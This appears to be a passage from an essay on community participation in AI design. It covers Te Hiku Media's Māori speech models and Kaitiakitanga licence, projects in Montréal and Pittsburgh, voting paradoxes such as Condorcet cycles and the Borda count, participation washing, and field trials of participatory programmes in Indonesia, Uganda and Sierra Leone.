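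Te Hiku held the model back because of the spelling fault. The station answers to the five tribes of the Far North, and the model no longer represented how they speak. Te Hiku had been willing to tolerate a different fault, a confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the spelling fault. They added about 90 hours of speech with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic audio that switches between languages. The next version spelled the words properly and had an even lower error rate. A company that judged the model only by its average error would probably have released the faulty version.

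The station also tries to control how others use its work through its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Users must return benefits to the community that supplied the data, and may not use the tools to discriminate, persecute or carry out surveillance (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). People who contribute recordings keep ownership of them, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. The licence cannot stop a company from training a model on Māori speech that it finds elsewhere.

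This kind of control is possible without financial independence. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that a government ministry funds Papa Reo, the station's seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools. Nor does everyone affected get a vote. Two or three data and language specialists reviewed the transcripts, and a speaker elsewhere in the country might have preferred to get the new model sooner. The specialists' authority is easier to accept because nine of the 11 people on the project are Indigenous and few Māori speakers are likely to object to the goal. The error rates do not show whether the technology has led more people to speak Māori.

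A more recent project shows how a university can hand over control. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan's team recorded a respected speaker reading thousands of sentences and built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Google funded the work with an unrestricted award that Keegan had not applied for, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026). Keegan decided not to release the voice publicly and began talks with the speaker's three tribes, saying that guardianship "needs to sit with them". *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) adds that a local company donated hosting and computing power for one year. After that, the tribes may have to pay to run the voice.

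### Two years of work in Montréal

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a much less clear result. Over two years, 30 community organisations in Montréal helped define what makes a public space inclusive. Mushkani condensed their 634 concepts into six criteria and collected 37,710 judgements about which of two images better met a criterion. Mushkani then used these judgements to retrain Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from text. At a workshop, residents compared the new model's images with the original's. They preferred the new model's images in 700 comparisons, the original's in 300, and neither in the other 1,100.

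The new model won 70% of the comparisons in which people had a preference, so the communities' two years of participation had some effect. But in more than half of all comparisons, residents had no preference. Mushkani considers these neutral answers a sign that people have not settled what they value, and argues that a city should discuss the disagreement instead of reducing it to a score. That may be right, but a neutral answer could also mean that the two images looked much alike, or that an image cannot show the quality in question, such as whether security guards chase teenagers away. In Mushkani's studies of real streets, residents agreed more about some easily visible qualities than about inclusivity. Discussion reduced their disagreement on some criteria but not on others.

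*Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) describes a smaller project in Pittsburgh, in which the researchers worked with a feminist makerspace on BizChat, an AI tool that helps small business owners write business plans. Thirty people used it, and one won a place in a grant-backed fashion week with her plan. Getting a plan so quickly and easily raised the question of whether owners were skipping the thinking that a plan is supposed to make them do, which a count of finished plans or hours saved would not show. The researchers also treat an informed decision not to use AI as a good result, although it would look like a failure in any count of users.

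### When the community has no single answer

Suppose a hospital asks its patients what a new AI system should achieve first: fewer deaths (D), shorter waits (W) or better privacy (P). The patients form three groups of equal size.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | D | W | P |
| Group 2 | W | P | D |
| Group 3 | P | D | W |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer D to W, groups 1 and 2 prefer W to P, and groups 2 and 3 prefer P to D. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the 18th century. Whichever option the hospital chooses, two thirds of the patients would prefer another one.

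If the hospital holds two votes in a row, the order decides the result. If D faces W first, D wins and then loses to P, but if W faces P first, W wins and then loses to D. An administrator who knew the rankings could get any of the three results by choosing which pair came first, and could truthfully say each time that a majority had voted for the winner.

A Borda count does not help here, because D, W and P tie with three points each. D, for example, gets two points from Group 1, none from Group 2 and one from Group 3. If the groups differ in size, the tie disappears but the disagreement remains. With 40 patients in Group 1 and 30 in each of the others, D wins with 110 points, ahead of W with 100 and P with 90, but 60 of the 100 patients still prefer P to D.

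The list of options can also affect the result of a vote. Lee and colleagues illustrate the Borda count with two voters, one who ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and one who ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *b* wins with three points, to two for *a* and one for *c*. Without *c*, which neither voter ranked first, *a* and *b* would tie.

An instruction to let the community decide is incomplete, as Baum's argument about aggregation would suggest. Someone still has to choose the options, the voting rule and how much weight each group gets, and these choices can determine the outcome even when everyone votes honestly.

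Asking people can still be useful, because a cycle arises only from a particular pattern of disagreement, and often one option beats all the others. In Pittsburgh, every participant's model favoured poorer areas, and participants disagreed mainly about how much. A hospital can also combine goals instead of choosing a single winner. It could reject any system that falls below a minimum standard of privacy, then divide its budget between preventing deaths and shortening waits.

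Communities can choose the rule for making a decision as well as the result. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a budget among projects, participants first vote online on how much of the money to allocate by individual votes and how much by broader fields of impact, and on the weight of each field. The algorithm runs only after this vote, so nobody can adjust the weights to suit a favourite project. A vote on the rule can also fail to produce a clear winner, but people may find it easier to agree on a fair procedure before they know who will gain from it.

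### Who takes part

Who gets a say in a project depends first on who is invited. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 AI projects that involved participants and interviewed five researchers with experience of such work. The projects mostly recruited people who would use a system to make decisions, or who created its data. Researchers usually did the recruiting, often through organisations. In a welfare project, this approach would tend to reach caseworkers before claimants. Some teams left people out because they were hard to reach or had only an indirect connection to the system, such as patients when the tool was for health workers.

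Participants also give up their time. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, separates participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warns that designers can exploit people's contributions. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour for a process that took four or five sessions, while Kim and colleagues gave the AI researchers they interviewed a $50 gift card for one hour. Inflation over the six years between the studies does not explain the fivefold difference. Low or no pay also affects who takes part. The volunteers in Pittsburgh needed a car and free time to be eligible, and all were white.

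Organisations often take part on behalf of others, as the pantry staff did for their clients. This helps when a project affects too many people to meet with, such as hundreds of thousands of mothers. But a charity's leaders also have to satisfy donors, so their priorities may differ from those of the people they represent. A team can check this by asking a random sample of those people whether they share the leaders' priorities. It can also publish a list of who did not take part.

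The most serious criticism is that participation can be just for show. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation washing", in which designers benefit from people's involvement and use it to make a decision look democratic. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane and colleagues, notes that participatory projects vary in form and aims, which makes it easy to call both a survey and a share of control "participation". *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, found from published projects and 12 interviews that most involvement was consultative. People could comment on a system but seldom had a say in whether to build it.

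Even people who contribute a working part of a system may not control it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes that many groups each supply a small model for developers to combine, and argues that this gives the contributors a legitimate claim on how the whole system is used. The paper acknowledges that its own test systems were "assembled and operated centrally, by us".

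Defenders of consultation can reply that it still corrects mistakes. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. When one staff member saw that many volunteers' models gave travel time no special weight, she wondered whether she had been listening only to those who complained. Many people also don't want control, which can take up their evenings for a year. These are good reasons to accept limited participation, but not to exaggerate how much influence participants have. A team could publish what participants asked for, what it changed as a result, and which decisions they could not influence.

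People can also act without a company inviting them onto a committee. For example, Birhane and colleagues mention Turkopticon, a tool that workers on Amazon's online job platform use to evaluate the employers who post tasks there.

### Whether participation improves results

Participants often say the process was fair. Everyone in the Pittsburgh study said the charity's openness to different groups increased their trust in it or in the algorithm, although the volunteer who worried about poverty lost some trust in the charity once she saw the staff's priorities. Such answers are weak evidence about results, because the people who stay for several sessions are probably those who like the project. Neither the Pittsburgh nor the Montréal project compared its system with one that designers built for the same purpose using their own priorities.

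Development economists have tested participation more rigorously, though in village projects and clinics rather than in AI. Benjamin Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Some villages chose projects by direct vote and others at the usual meetings. Villagers who voted were much more satisfied and expected to benefit more, but their projects were largely similar to those chosen at meetings. A designer judging by satisfaction alone would have concluded that voting led to much better projects.

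Results on health have been inconsistent. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 Ugandan communities. In half of them, residents and health workers discussed the local clinic's performance and agreed on a plan that residents would monitor. A year later, deaths among children under five were 33% lower in those communities than in the others. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson reported a much larger trial of a similar programme, covering 376 Ugandan health centres. Treatment improved slightly, but child deaths did not fall. The larger trial is the better guide to what to expect from a new programme, though conditions in Uganda had also changed between the two studies.

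Participation also doesn't reliably shift power within a community. A programme in Sierra Leone gave villages grants, along with intensive help to include women and young people in decisions. *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), by Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel, found better local facilities and some economic gains, but no lasting change in how villages made decisions or who took part.

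The experiment closest to the question of who defines the good is *Targeting the Poor* (2012), in which Vivi Alatas and colleagues compared two ways of choosing whom to pay in a cash programme across 640 Indonesian villages and neighbourhoods. In some places, officials used a formula based on households' possessions, much like the one in Jordan. In others, residents met and ranked their neighbours from richest to poorest. If poverty meant living on less than two dollars a day, the residents made somewhat more mistakes than the formula. Favouritism by local leaders did not explain this. The residents seemed to have a different idea of poverty, which included a household's ability to earn, and their rankings were closer to how people rated their own situation. People were also more satisfied with the result where residents had done the ranking.

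Participation would appear to make the programme less accurate if an evaluator measured only consumption, but more accurate if the evaluator used the residents' own idea of poverty. A trial of a participatory AI project would face the same difficulty, since the participants may have rejected the evaluator's planned measure. The evaluator could at least agree on a measure with them before the trial and report it alongside the one the funder prefers.
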